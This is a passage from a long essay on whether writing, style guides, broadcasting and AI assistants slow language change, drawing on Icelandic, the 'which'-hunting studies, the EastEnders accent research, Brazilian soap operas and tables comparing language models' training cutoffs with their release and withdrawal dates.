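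Even a clear difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret. The German handbook article *Sprachwandel und Schriftlichkeit* ("Language Change and Writing") estimates that only 10–15% of languages have an established written culture. These languages also tend to have schools, governments and many speakers, any of which might affect how fast they change.

Writing can also start changes. The same article argues that writers can't point at things or rely on a shared situation, so they develop more complex ways of joining clauses, which speakers can then adopt. In *Language change*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, Lehmann (2025) cites research on German as evidence that some grammatical changes began in writing. *Literacy enhances lexical variation, not quantity, in adult oral production* (Gedik, 2025) links literacy to a more varied vocabulary in adults' speech. Reading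 may therefore give speakers more variants to choose from, including old ones.

### Icelandic

Icelandic is the usual example of a language whose change has been slowed by writing. Icelanders today can read the sagas, prose narratives from the Middle Ages, with much less help than English speakers need for English of the same age. Hellenisteukontos' *Did the written word slow the evolution of language?* (2016), a linguistics blog post, reports the widely held view that universal literacy and familiarity with the sagas are the reason. It explains the effect through prestige, with old records supporting a conservative version of the language that schools teach and people imitate when they want to sound formal.

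Icelandic is also a rare case in which a campaign reversed a sound change. In the early twentieth century, many Icelanders had begun to merge certain vowels, so that "viður" ("wood") and "veður" ("weather") sounded alike. Schools taught children to keep them apart, and the merger, which Icelanders call *flámæli*, largely disappeared. The spelling helped because it still distinguished the vowels.

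But Iceland is also a remote island, and linguists have long thought that isolation slows language change. For most of its history, few adults arrived who had to learn Icelandic, and some linguists attribute the loss of complicated word endings in other languages to adult learners. The evidence that adult learners simplify a language is mixed. Language Hat's *The evolution of complex grammars* quotes a press report on research that found languages with many non-native speakers were no less grammatically complex, apparently because complexity changes too slowly to adapt to a society's immediate circumstances.

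Icelandic pronunciation has changed a good deal since the sagas, but the language looks more stable in writing because nineteenth-century reformers modelled the modern spelling on the medieval language.

Faroese is probably the best available comparison with Icelandic. Both descend from the same language and are spoken on small, remote islands, but Faroese had no standard spelling until 1846. It has also lost more of the old endings than Icelandic has. This fits the literacy explanation, but Danish was the language of the church and the courts in the Faroe Islands for centuries, so greater contact with another language could also explain the loss.

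### Written standards that no longer match speech

In other places, conservative writing did little to slow change in speech. In *Language change*, a message in the same exchange as Lehmann's, Joo (2025) lists Finnish, Burmese, Arabic and Tamil as languages whose written form stayed conservative while the spoken form changed considerably. A child in Cairo, for example, grows up speaking Egyptian Arabic but learns at school to write a standard based on a much older form of the language.

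Finnish may not belong on the list. Laakso (2025), in *Language change*, replied that modern standard Finnish is largely a product of nineteenth-century planning. The planners combined features of very different western and eastern dialects, and the result looks more archaic than it is. A standard can therefore lead people to use a combination of old-looking forms that no community had used before, much as post-training can shift a language model's style.

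In Latin, the case with the longest record, the backing of church and state kept the written language fairly stable for centuries but did not stop the spoken language from turning into early French. Roth (2010), in *One, Two, Many Latins*, notes that a written form can keep archaic grammar and vocabulary while the spoken form changes. In 813, a church council at Tours told clergy to preach in the "rustic Roman language" or in German so that congregations could understand them. Lehmann calls this decision the standard citation for the split between written Latin and the speech that became the Romance languages.

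This is a large-scale example of Trott's selective freeze. However, hardly anyone in a ninth-century congregation could read, whereas nearly all Icelanders could by the end of the eighteenth century. A written standard may affect speech only if enough people read and write it, and literacy today is closer to Iceland's then than to that of the congregations at Tours.

A shared standard can also keep the language of separate populations similar. The Hellenisteukontos post argues that American and British English would have become different languages by now without common written norms. Even if this is right, it concerns how much the two differ, not how fast they change.

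Writing is not conservative everywhere. Cameron (2017), in *The internet makes writing as innovative as speech*, argues that when a medium acquires new functions, people create new forms for them. Group chats are writing, but no editor or teacher checks them. Schools, courts and publishers probably did more than the medium itself to keep older writing conservative.

### Births and deaths of words in books

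Researchers can also look for slowing within print. In *Statistical Laws Governing Fluctuations in Word Use from Word Birth to Word Death*, Petersen, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2012) used Google's counts of more than ten million distinct word forms in English, Spanish and Hebrew books from 1800 to 2008. They calculated each form's share of all the words printed each year. A form's "birth" was the first year when that share was at least 5% of its median over the form's recorded lifetime, and its "death" was the last such year. They calculated yearly birth and death rates by dividing the number of births and deaths by the number of distinct forms in print that year.

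The birth rate of words fell and their death rate rose, most clearly after the 1950s. Petersen and colleagues linked both trends to word processors, automatic spell-checkers and stricter editing at publishing houses. They wrote that a spell-checker boosts the "reproductive fitness" of the words it recognises at the expense of misspelled and non-standard ones. At face value, the falling birth rate would mean that fewer new words were entering print, and the rising death rate would mean that old forms were disappearing faster. If spell-checkers preserved old usage, one would expect old forms to disappear more slowly.

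The linguist Mark Liberman replied within days, in Language Log's *The birth and death of typos*, that the paper was really about strings of letters that scanning software read from printed pages, not words. Every misprint, scanning error and fragment of a word split across two lines therefore counts as a separate word. For example, printers in the early nineteenth century still used a long *s* that looks like an *f*, so software can misread "such" as "fuch". Liberman concluded that essentially all of the increase in word deaths, and perhaps most of the fall in word births, came from changes in the number of spelling, typesetting and scanning errors.

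Petersen and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They looked through the lists and found that most of the changes in the last 10 to 20 years came about because misspellings and nonsensical print errors disappeared, and because fewer new misspellings and genuinely new words appeared. They named scanning errors as the main source of error in their rates. They also noted that many recent books entered the database as digital files without being scanned, which would remove misreadings from the record regardless of any change in the language.

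Liberman also suspected that some words were counted as dead only because the series ends in 2008. A rare word that appears in print about every 20 years and last appeared in 1995 would count as dead, although it may appear again after 2008.

Petersen and colleagues also calculated how much each form's share grew or shrank from one year to the next, which comes closer to measuring the rate of change. The spread of these growth rates narrowed between 1850 and 2000, with interruptions such as the Second World War, as it would if usage in print were becoming more stable. But a larger sample also narrows the spread. The count of a form that occurs 10 times in a year's scanned books varies by about 30% by chance, compared with about 3% for a form that occurs 1,000 times. The number of scanned books grew enormously, so part of the narrowing is probably due to the larger sample.

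The growth in use of new words fluctuated most about 30 to 50 years after they first appeared. Petersen and colleagues suggested that this is when a word becomes common enough for dictionaries to include it. Liberman doubted that dictionaries played any role, because many of the strings name presidents, battles and inventions, which go in and out of public attention.

Despite this criticism, it is plausible that editing and spell-checkers made spelling in print more uniform. This slows language change only if some of the forms they removed would otherwise have spread. The misspelling "recieve", for example, was not on its way to replacing "receive". A new word such as "blog" is a better test, because a spell-checker underlines it until the developer adds it to the dictionary. Researchers could compare new words that entered such dictionaries early with equally common ones that entered late.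 Petersen and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their remark about fitness is only a hypothesis.

### The rule against "which"

The effect of style guides is better documented, at least for one small point of English grammar. Writers can choose between "the book that impressed me" and "the book which impressed me". According to the linguist Olofsson, attempts to regulate this choice seem to have started with H. W. Fowler, who proposed in a 1926 book that writers reserve "that" for clauses that define the noun and "which" for clauses that only add information. An American version of the book followed in 1957. *The Elements of Style*, a very popular American guide by William Strunk and E. B. White, tells careful writers to "go which-hunting".

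Style guides seem to have shifted writers from "which" to "that". Lars Hinrichs, Benedikt Szmrecsanyi and Axel Bohmann analysed 16,868 clauses where either word was possible, taken from British and American publications. Writers moved strongly towards "that" between 1961 and 1991/92, according to the Linguistic Society of America's *Which-hunting and the hegemony of style guides* (2015). Bohmann and Schultz's *Sacred That and Wicked Which* (2011) had earlier examined the same four collections of texts, each of about a million words. By 1991, "which" was the least common option in American texts, behind "that" and leaving the word out ("the house Jack built"). British writers moved in the same direction, but more gradually.

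It is less certain whether the guides caused the shift. There is some evidence that they did. The guides also discouraged passives, and texts with few passives had more "that". American students also learn these rules in compulsory writing courses, which British universities don't have. But many guides also condemned prepositions at the ends of clauses, and texts with more of these had more "that" too. This was the strongest predictor in Bohmann and Schultz's analysis. "That", active verbs and final prepositions are all informal, so written English may just have been moving closer to speech.

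Hinrichs and Szmrecsanyi, in *Which-hunting and the Standard English relative clause*, combine the two explanations and call the shift "institutionally backed colloquialization". They found that the link between using "that" and following other rules grew stronger from the 1960s to the 1990s, with American writers in the lead. However, Language Log's *Which-hunting* shows "that" rising about as much in Google's British books as in its American ones. This counts against any explanation based on American handbooks, although Google's counts are much cruder than the other studies' counts of tagged clauses.

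However much the rule contributed to the shift, it supported a fast change that reversed an earlier trend, rather than slowing change. Written British English seems to have moved sharply towards "which" between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, according to figures by Catherine Ball. Bohmann and Schultz cite these figures with reservations because they rest on only 583 examples from four centuries.

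Attempts to defend an old form have been less successful. According to research that Bohmann and Schultz review, eighteenth-century grammarians had a slight, temporary effect on the English subjunctive (as in "if he *be* late") but could not stop its decline in Britain. Later critics could not stop "hopefully" from coming to mean "it is to be hoped that". Hinrichs, Szmrecsanyi and Bohmann likewise found prescription "most successful" when it favours a form more informal than the alternatives, according to a summary of their results. Abdulhai and colleagues found that commercial language models pushed in nearly the opposite direction, removing colloquialisms from student essays. If assistants only gave advice, these cases would suggest that people would largely ignore it and keep their colloquialisms.

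### From style guides to chat assistants

Assistants share some of the properties that made written standards influential. Much of the influence of old texts came from the belief that they were correct, and people who ask an assistant to "correct" or "polish" a message give its choices a similar authority. An assistant is also a fixed reference, like a saga, until it is updated. Usage guides have sold millions of copies, but far more people than that use ChatGPT each week.

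However, a style guide works only if the writer reads the rule, remembers it and agrees with it. In 1961, 35 years after Fowler's proposal, "which" was still common in the clauses where he had wanted "that". An assistant can apply a rule directly to the sentence, and the writer may never learn that the rule exists. Writers could ignore the campaign against "hopefully" by doing nothing, but they have to notice an assistant's edit and change it back. The campaign's failure is therefore weak evidence that a conservative assistant would fail too.

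Earlier writing software falls between the two. A spell-checker compares single words with a list. It may underline "tokenmaxxing", but it can't replace the word with "making extensive use of AI tools". Microsoft Word's grammar checker has flagged "which" in defining clauses and suggested "that", applying Fowler's rule automatically. However, most of the shift from "which" to "that" in American publications came before people had such software.

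Human copy editors are a closer match to language models because they rewrite other people's sentences, and they probably removed some of the "which"es that disappeared from American print. But they edited only text that was going to a publisher, while an AI assistant can make the same kind of edit in a message to a colleague or a landlord.

An assistant can also use a new word that its user introduces during a conversation, whereas the text of a saga is fixed. Developers replace models every year or two, so a model's language has much less time to fall behind speech than written Latin had in the centuries before the council at Tours recognised the gap.

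In one respect, though, an assistant's old usage may be more influential than a book's. Readers of a saga know that its language is old and can admire it without copying it into an e-mail. When a colleague sends a message polished by an assistant, the recipient sees the colleague's name and today's date, and will normally assume the colleague writes that way now.

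## Radio and television

Many people believe that radio and television have made everyone speak alike. The linguist Jane Stuart-Smith explains in *The view from the couch* that broadcasting let huge numbers of dialect speakers hear the standard variety of their language at home, and people assumed that this variety would have prestige everywhere. Newsreaders also resemble the committed speakers in the mathematical models, because they influence millions of people without adapting to any of them. If hearing the standard variety were enough to keep people's speech close to it, regional accents should have faded during the twentieth century, and it should have been hard for new pronunciations to spread.

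The Canadian linguist Jack Chambers wrote about this belief in the 1998 book *Language Myths*. In *Talk the Talk?*, a later essay for the American broadcaster PBS, he accepts that television spreads words. His example is a seven-year-old who says "punk'd", meaning tricked, because of an MTV series that is on too late for him to watch. But Chambers sees "zero evidence" that television spreads changes in pronunciation or grammar, and offers three cases in support. In inner-city Philadelphia, the speech of segregated African Americans was moving further from other dialects, although they heard standard American English for up to eight hours a day on television and at school. Uptalk, the habit of ending statements with a rising tone, spread through the English-speaking world before any national newsreader used it. And Vincent, a hearing boy whose deaf parents signed with him and encouraged him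 to watch television, could not speak at age three.

Vincent's case suggests that television can't teach a first language, but learning one is much harder than picking up a new vowel at 14. Uptalk shows that a change can spread without television's help. Only the Philadelphia case bears directly on whether broadcasting slows language change, because people there kept changing their speech while hearing a standard variety for much of the day.

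### Accents that grew further apart

William Labov, who studied American pronunciation for decades, reports a similar pattern in *Dialect Diversity in America*: the dialects of Los Angeles, Dallas, Chicago, Buffalo, Philadelphia and New York differ more from each other than they did a hundred years ago. In NPR's *American accent undergoing great vowel shift* (2006), he said that the pronunciation of "man" has moved towards "men" in many parts of the country. In some regions only words ending in *m* or *n* have changed, but around the Great Lakes every word with that vowel has. Whatever the mass media do, he said, "it doesn't affect the way we speak everyday".

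The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drifting Apart, in So Many Words* also quotes a scholar who disagreed, Stewart, who argued that American dialects had been fading since the First World War as the middle class grew and people moved around more. Labov and Stewart may both have been partly right. Labov told VOA (2005) that many local dialects were dying out while regional ones grew stronger. A small town can lose its own way of speaking and sound more like the nearest city, while that city sounds less like cities elsewhere. More recent studies have found younger people in some northern cities, such as Syracuse and Lansing, abandoning parts of the vowel pattern that Labov documented, so the divergence may not have continued everywhere.

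Labov's findings allow a rough estimate of how much weight people give to broadcast speech. In the earlier equation for a source that never changes, a new variant spreads only if its own advantage, *s*, is greater than the pull of that source, *m*. A vowel change that takes about 50 years to spread from 1% to 50% of speakers has an *s* of roughly 0.1 per year. If people revised their pronunciation once a year by copying whatever they had recently heard, a standard that supplied a third of the speech around them would have an *m* of about 0.33, enough to stop the change. The changes went ahead, so people probably copy an hour of television much less than an hour of conversation. Another possible reason is that most adults revise their vowels far less often than once a year, which would make *m* smaller for any source.

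### Dialects that disappeared

Outside the English-speaking world, linguists more often hold broadcasting partly responsible for the loss of dialects. Stuart-Smith cites such claims about German, Danish, Dutch, Swahili and Japanese, among others. Most of these linguists treat broadcasting as one of several causes, along with schooling and greater mobility after the Second World War. Few researchers have compared what individuals watch with how they speak. Stuart-Smith lists two studies of Brazilian Portuguese that linked contact with the media to more standard grammar, and one of Italian dialect speakers that found no such link. Chambers objects that regional languages such as Piedmontese in Italy were already well into decline when national networks arrived.

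Even if broadcasting helped eliminate dialects, it did not necessarily slow change. Suppose that 90% of people in a valley used the local word for "potato" in 1950, and only 10% did in 1990 because most people had switched to the standard word. The valley's speech changed quickly, but variety fell because the valley now sounds more like the capital. Linguists call this process dialect levelling. Counts of lost dialect words don't show how fast the standard language itself changes afterwards.

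### London consonants in Glasgow

In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) studied whether television influenced individual speakers. They looked at two pronunciations typical of Cockney, the working-class dialect of London. One replaces "th" with "f", so that "think" becomes "fink". The other replaces the "l" in words like "milk" with a vowel similar to the one in "good". Both had appeared occasionally in Glasgow for decades, but they spread rapidly in the 1990s. Journalists suspected that the cause was television dramas set in London, especially *EastEnders*, a soap opera with about 18 million viewers.

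*Some data on television as a factor in accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007) gives figures for 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district. In 2003, they read a list of words aloud and chatted in pairs of friends with no researcher in the room. When reading, the groups of adolescents used "f" for "th" between 46% and 66% of the time, compared with 1% or less among adults. In conversation, the adolescent groups ranged from 22% to 55%, and the adults used it 2% of the time or less.

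The researchers asked the adolescents about their contact with other dialects, attitudes to accents, social life, music, computers, films, sport and television. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a pronunciation when the other factors stay the same. Stuart-Smith (2017) recalls in *Bridging the gap(s)* that the position of the sound in the word was the strongest factor, followed by the adolescents' social practices, strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders* and, more weakly, contact with friends and relatives in England. Naming the soap as a favourite programme was one example of engagement. According to the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013), simply being exposed to television was not enough, and interaction with peers had a much stronger effect.

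The evidence about peers is partly indirect because it relies on adolescents' answers about going out at weekends, disliking school and breaking uniform rules to indicate how much they took part in the local street culture where the new pronunciations were common.

The 2007 analysis, an earlier one of the same recordings, gives the strength of each link as an odds ratio:

| Pronunciation | Engagement with *EastEnders* | Contact with relatives in England | Local social life |
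|---|---|---|---|
| "f" for "th", reading | 2.4 (favourite programme) | 1.4 | 1.6 (dislikes school) |
| "f" for "th", conversation | 1.4 (favourite characters) | no link | 1.2 (goes out on weekend nights) |
| vowel for "l", reading | 6.3 (likes it, criticises soap characters) | 1.2 | 4.6 (breaks uniform rules) |
| vowel for "l", conversation | 2.0 (favourite programme or characters) | no link | no link |

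An odds ratio of 2.4 means that an adolescent who would otherwise say "f" in half of the words says it in about 71% of them. The answers were on different scales, so the numbers can't be used to rank the three factors. But of the three, only engagement with the soap has a link in every row.

Because this study is correlational, it can't show that watching *EastEnders* changed anyone's speech, only that a link remains after allowing for the other things the researchers measured. In 2007, Stuart-Smith gave two other possible explanations. Adolescents who already spoke this way may have preferred programmes set in London, or the link may reflect something unmeasured, such as a liking for Cockney that they did not admit to. The same analysis also linked watching snooker to using "f" in reading, as in "fink" for "think", with an odds ratio of 4.8, though it is hard to believe that watching snooker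 caused this pronunciation.

The results also depended on who was in the sample and when the researchers asked. For a third pronunciation, "v" in words like "brother", the link with television disappeared when the researchers left out one boy who used "v" far more than anyone else. They returned to the two younger groups a year later. According to *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, the project's final report, a first analysis of the new answers linked having *EastEnders* as a favourite with less use of "f", although liking two other London programmes was still linked with more. That analysis had not yet accounted for factors other than television.

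If television influenced the adolescents' speech, it was not through deliberate imitation. Most of them disliked the London accent, and when the researchers asked them to imitate an *EastEnders* actor, they found it very difficult. They described the accent of Phil Mitchell, one of the soap's tough characters, as "posh" (Stoyle, 2014). Stuart-Smith found no television catchphrases in the 18 conversations. She thinks television strengthens changes already in progress, at least in pronunciation and grammar.

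On this reading, a central broadcaster sped up a change away from the standard. It also reduced one kind of variety by making Glasgow's consonants more like London's, though the adolescents' vowels did not shift that way.

Carvalho (2004), in *I speak like the guys on TV*, describes another change in a bilingual town on the border between Uruguay and Brazil. Speakers of the local Portuguese had begun to pronounce *ti* and *di* roughly as "chee" and "jee", as people do in Brazilian cities. Carvalho argues that the groups who adopted these sounds wanted to be more urban, and that Brazilian television indirectly sped up the change by giving them a model. The evidence for television's role is qualitative, and Stuart-Smith notes that it includes no correlation between viewing and pronunciation. But it suggests that television's influence worked differently here than in Glasgow, since these viewers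 were consciously looking for a way to speak.

### Soap operas and family size

The evidence on social norms is stronger because television reached different places in different years. Researchers can compare changes in places that had just received a signal with changes in places that did not yet have one. This rules out many of the alternative explanations that weaken the Glasgow study.

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used this method in *Soap Operas and Fertility* to study Rede Globo, the main producer of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*. In 1970, Brazilian women were having 5.8 children on average. Families in the novelas were much smaller. In a sample of 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one, according to a 2008 working paper by La Ferrara and colleagues.

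The working paper uses census data from 1970 to 1991 for 3,475 areas. During the 1980s, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about 0.6 percentage points lower, or 6% below the average, if she could receive Globo. This is similar to the difference associated with two more years of education. There was no significant effect on women under 25, but the reduction was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

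Births in an area did not start to fall before Globo's signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas made no difference. Both findings are evidence against the possibility that Globo expanded first into areas where families were already shrinking. Governments had also handed out many broadcasting licences as political favours, which makes it less likely that the order of expansion followed local birth rates.

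Several results suggest that the content of the programmes mattered, not just the arrival of television. SBT, a rival network that relied on programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect was larger for women close in age to that year's main female characters. Parents who could receive Globo were also more likely to name their children after characters in that year's novelas. This conflicts with the claim, which Chambers takes from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, that names in the media follow the names parents already choose.

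Average family size in Brazil halved between 1970 and 1991. Even if every woman had gained a signal, a 6% reduction would account for only about an eighth of that fall. The census records births but not opinions, so it can't show whether people changed their idea of a proper family or only their own plans.

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster's 2009 study of cable television in rural India used surveys of people's attitudes in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, a period when 21 of the villages gained cable. After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, less preference for sons, and less acceptance of men beating their wives. In their 2007 working paper, they said the effects were equivalent in some cases to about five years of education. However, 21 villages is a small number, and some women may have learned from television which answers sound modern without changing their minds.

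In an experiment in Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck had some groups listen for a year to a radio soap opera about reducing prejudice and conflict, and others to one about health. Those who heard about reconciliation changed their view of what people around them approve of, and some of their behaviour, but their personal beliefs hardly changed. This suggests that broadcasting can change a social norm without much effect on what people personally believe.

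### Who writes the script, and who answers

The Brazilian programmes changed a norm because the values they presented were ahead of their audience's. Some of the scriptwriters had fallen out with the military government, and they used the novelas to promote ideas such as women's emancipation. If the network had shown only happy, large families, it might well have delayed the fall in births. Developers have a similar influence over a language model's stated values through post-training, so even a model with an old knowledge cutoff could promote a norm that most of its users do not yet hold.

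A large audience was not enough either. In the 2007 analysis of the Glasgow data, adolescents who watched more television in general did not use the London pronunciations more, and they used some of them less. Use of the pronunciations was linked instead to a programme they cared about. It is unclear whether an assistant that tidies up e-mails can hold people's attention similarly, though some people talk to chatbots for company.

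Chambers argues that television has only a weak effect on speech because it is a "one-way street". Neighbours and colleagues talk with us, and we may borrow from each other's speech, but a newsreader never replies. Chatbots do reply, and in an experiment people adopted words from one. If Chambers is right about the reason, chatbots could influence language more than television did.

But replying is only part of what makes friends influential. In Glasgow, the new consonants had become associated with being tough and streetwise, so teenagers who used them could come across that way to their peers. Sounding like a chatbot is unlikely to improve someone's image in the same way. Most chatbot conversations are also typed, so there is no accent to copy.

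Television can also keep up with new language more easily than a snapshot model can. Soap opera writers can hear a new expression and use it in an episode a few months later.

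## How far language models lag behind current usage

The newest language models lag only a few months behind current human usage at first, but the lag grows with every month that people keep using the same model.

### Release, cutoff and retirement dates

Developers publish most of the dates needed to calculate this lag. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists withdrawal dates for Claude models, and its *Models overview* and *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* give their training cutoffs. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the release date of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's cutoff. OpenAI has announced shutdown dates for older models, and Google records releases and shutdowns in its Gemini release notes. The lags in the table run from the end of the cutoff month, or from the exact day where the developer gives one.

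| Model | Cutoff | Released | Withdrawn | Lag at release | Lag at withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 Nov 2026 | 9 Nov 2027 or later | 4 months | at least 16 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 Sept 2026 | 8 Sept 2027 or later | 4 months | at least 16 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 Sept 2026 | no date announced | 5 months | unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Jan 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 10 months | 13 months |
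| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 29 Sept 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 2 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5 | 30 Sept 2024 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 10 months | 26 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 7 months | 23 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1 Oct 2023 | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 10 months | 39 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | Aug 2023 | 4 March 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 6 months | 28 months |

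The three models from 2026 were four or five months behind at release, compared with six to ten months for most of the older ones. But every model with a known or earliest withdrawal date ends up more than a year behind if people use it until that date. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o in January 2027, its training text will be more than three years old. The earliest withdrawal date for GPT-6 Astra comes from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* and applies to Amazon's cloud service.

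Most chat assistant users get a newer model long before the old one disappears. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI introduced a model for software developers that matches the latest one in ChatGPT, and it had updated that model three times by 7 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, according to the tracking site endoflife.date.

A newer model doesn't always have a later cutoff, though. Anthropic's latest Fable model was four months behind in June 2026 and seven by the end of August. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable 5.1's cutoff as June 2026, so switching to it on 1 September reduced the lag to two months. Fable 5.2 followed in November with the same cutoff, so switching to it did not reduce the lag. Google's *Gemini models* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

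Businesses that build a model into their own software often keep it longer, because a new model can behave differently and must be tested first. In September 2026, Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users but said it would keep serving existing users until further notice. By early December, these customers were using models whose training text had ended 22 months earlier. Developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Llama-3.1-8B, which edited messages most heavily in Chen and Chen's test, has a cutoff of December 2023, which will stay the same for as long as people use it.

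The 1.5-year lag assumed in the earlier equations is therefore too long for people who use the latest chat assistants and too short for some business software. This comparison assumes that the developers' dates are accurate.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's effective cutoff is the date whose text it matches best. Jeffrey Cheng, Marc Marone and colleagues measured it in *Dated Data* (2024) by testing how well various freely available models predicted monthly versions of the same Wikipedia pages, spanning several years. They used perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that come next. If a model's training text represented Wikipedia as it stood at the stated cutoff, perplexity should have been lowest for that month's version. For several models, it was lowest for a considerably older version.

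Cheng and colleagues found two causes of this lag. First, developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages whose new collections contain many old pages and old copies of pages that have since changed. Second, developers try to delete duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ by a few words. A popular article from 2019 may therefore appear in the training text many times, on different websites, while the version revised last month appears once.

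*Set the Clock* (2024), by Bowen Zhao and colleagues, found a similar delay in answers to questions. Llama 2 had a 2022 cutoff, but on questions whose answers change from year to year, it mostly gave answers that were correct in earlier years, such as 2019. Further training aimed at 2022 improved its answers by up to 62%. The model had therefore already learned many of the newer facts, and its developer could have made it use them more often.

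Some developers now acknowledge the difference. Anthropic gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date until which a model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this is February 2025, although its training data runs to July 2025. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but states that in some domains the model's knowledge may end in January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. In those domains, the model was 19 months behind at release instead of five. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on an earlier model, so Google probably added newer text on some subjects to a model that had already learned most of its language from older text.

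All of these dates concern facts, and the lag in usage may be longer. A single article can be enough to establish who won an election. But how often people write "couch" instead of "sofa" is a frequency, and the model estimates it from text written over many years. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a new variant is still rare, and that its share grows by a fraction *s* each year. Suppose also that the amount of training text falls off exponentially with age, so that the average text is *A* years old at the cutoff. The variant's share of the whole collection is then its share at the cutoff divided by 1 + *sA*. People last used the variant that rarely

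*L* = ln(1 + *sA*)/*s*

years before the cutoff. If the average text is five years old (an invented figure), a slow change with *s* = 0.1 has a share in the collection equal to 67% of its current share, which puts the model about four years behind before anyone has used it. A fast-growing slang word with *s* = 0.5 has only 29% of its current share there, and *L* is 2.5 years. In this example, both delays are longer than the few months between a cutoff and a release.

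The calculation treats a model as an average of all its training text, but models predict words from context, so a request that mentions a phone from 2026 makes the wording of recent phone reviews more likely. Developers can also give recent text more weight. Even an accurate published cutoff is therefore not enough to determine how far a model's usage lags.

### Tests of new words and meanings

Tests of how models handle new words provide more direct evidence. For *NEO-BENCH* (2024), Jonathan Zheng, Alan Ritter and Wei Xu collected about 2,500 English words that emerged between 2020 and 2023. They compared sentences containing a new word with nearly identical sentences that used an older substitute. A single new word nearly halved the quality of the models' translations. Models with later training cutoffs did better, as one would expect if the age of the training text caused part of the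 problem.

Models can struggle even with new words that appeared before their training cutoff. In *KoAGE*, the Korean test described earlier, proprietary models failed to define almost two-thirds of these words. A word coined six months before the cutoff is still rare in the training text. Models therefore have little information about words coined shortly before the cutoff, and almost none about words coined after it.

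How well a model understands a word also depends on how much of the word's use happens where developers can collect it. In 2025, Manisha Mehta and Fausto Giunchiglia tested four language models on 100 expressions used by children born after about 2010. The models understood the basic meaning of about 60% to 70% of them, roughly as many as the children's parents did. Children of that age understood nearly all of them. The models did worse when an expression could be praise or mockery depending on who said it to whom. The test was small, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models several times. But much of this language appears in games, videos and private chats, and a later training cutoff adds little about expressions people rarely use in public text.

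When an existing word gains a new meaning, no unfamiliar spelling marks the change. If teenagers start to use "cook" to mean "perform well", a model's training data already contains the word millions of times, nearly always about food. *The dynamics of meaning through time* (Alrefaie, Salem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe what a term had meant in each decade from the 1920s to the 2020s. GPT-4o scored 22 for accuracy on "data mining", and the smallest Llama 2 model scored zero. The study covered only two terms, "data mining" and "Michael Jackson", so it is very weak evidence about ordinary vocabulary. It also measured whether models can describe a term's history, not whether they use its latest meaning. A model could correctly explain the new sense of "cook" and still write as if the word always referred to food.

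### Web search and long prompts

Many assistants can now search the web, which greatly reduces the problem of understanding new words. When a user writes "The team has been tokenmaxxing since April", the assistant can search for the unfamiliar word and add the pages it finds to the text that the model reads before answering. These pages usually include a definition and several examples. For that conversation, the model has more information about the word than its training provided. The improvement in the Korean test after one example sentence suggests that this should work well.

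Search is less help when a request contains no unfamiliar words. Suppose the manager instead asks, "Write a memo asking the team to stop using AI just to push up their usage figures." The model has no obvious reason to look anything up, so it writes the memo with the vocabulary it learned in training. An older model will probably write something like "excessive use of AI tools", while a colleague who had spent the spring of 2026 in the same office might well have written "tokenmaxxing". Search gives models new words that people ask about, but a word spreads through a model's own writing only if the model uses it unprompted.

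A long prompt can supply such words without a search. Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), which Anthropic equates to roughly 555,000 words. The manager could paste in all of the team's messages from the past year and ask for a memo in the same style. Those messages would include words the team had invented itself, as well as "tokenmaxxing". Models readily copy from recent text in the prompt, as the naming experiments with simulated players showed. But few people will do this for a short memo, and the effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves the messages and includes them in later prompts.

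None of these tests measured how often a model uses a new word when the request doesn't contain it. NEO-BENCH came closest by measuring perplexity, since a model that gives a word a low probability will rarely write it. Models with later cutoffs had lower perplexity on sentences with new words. A direct test would ask a model for thousands of texts on subjects where people have recently started to use a new word, then compare how often the word appears in those texts and in human texts from the same month. Running the test with and without web search would show how much search reduces the lag in the model's own writing.

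### Written sources and human ratings

Even a model with no lag would not write the way people talk, because training text is mostly written or scripted. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* gives an example from Latin. Cicero wrote about 10% of the Latin that survives, but his works contain 70% of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic". These figures imply that he used the word about 21 times as often as the other writers whose work survives, so an estimate of its frequency based on all surviving Latin would be three times too high for everyone but him. Scripts are similarly skewed compared with conversation. According to the same essay, police dramas make up a quarter of prime-time television programming, so a model trained on scripts is exposed to far more interrogations than most people ever hear.

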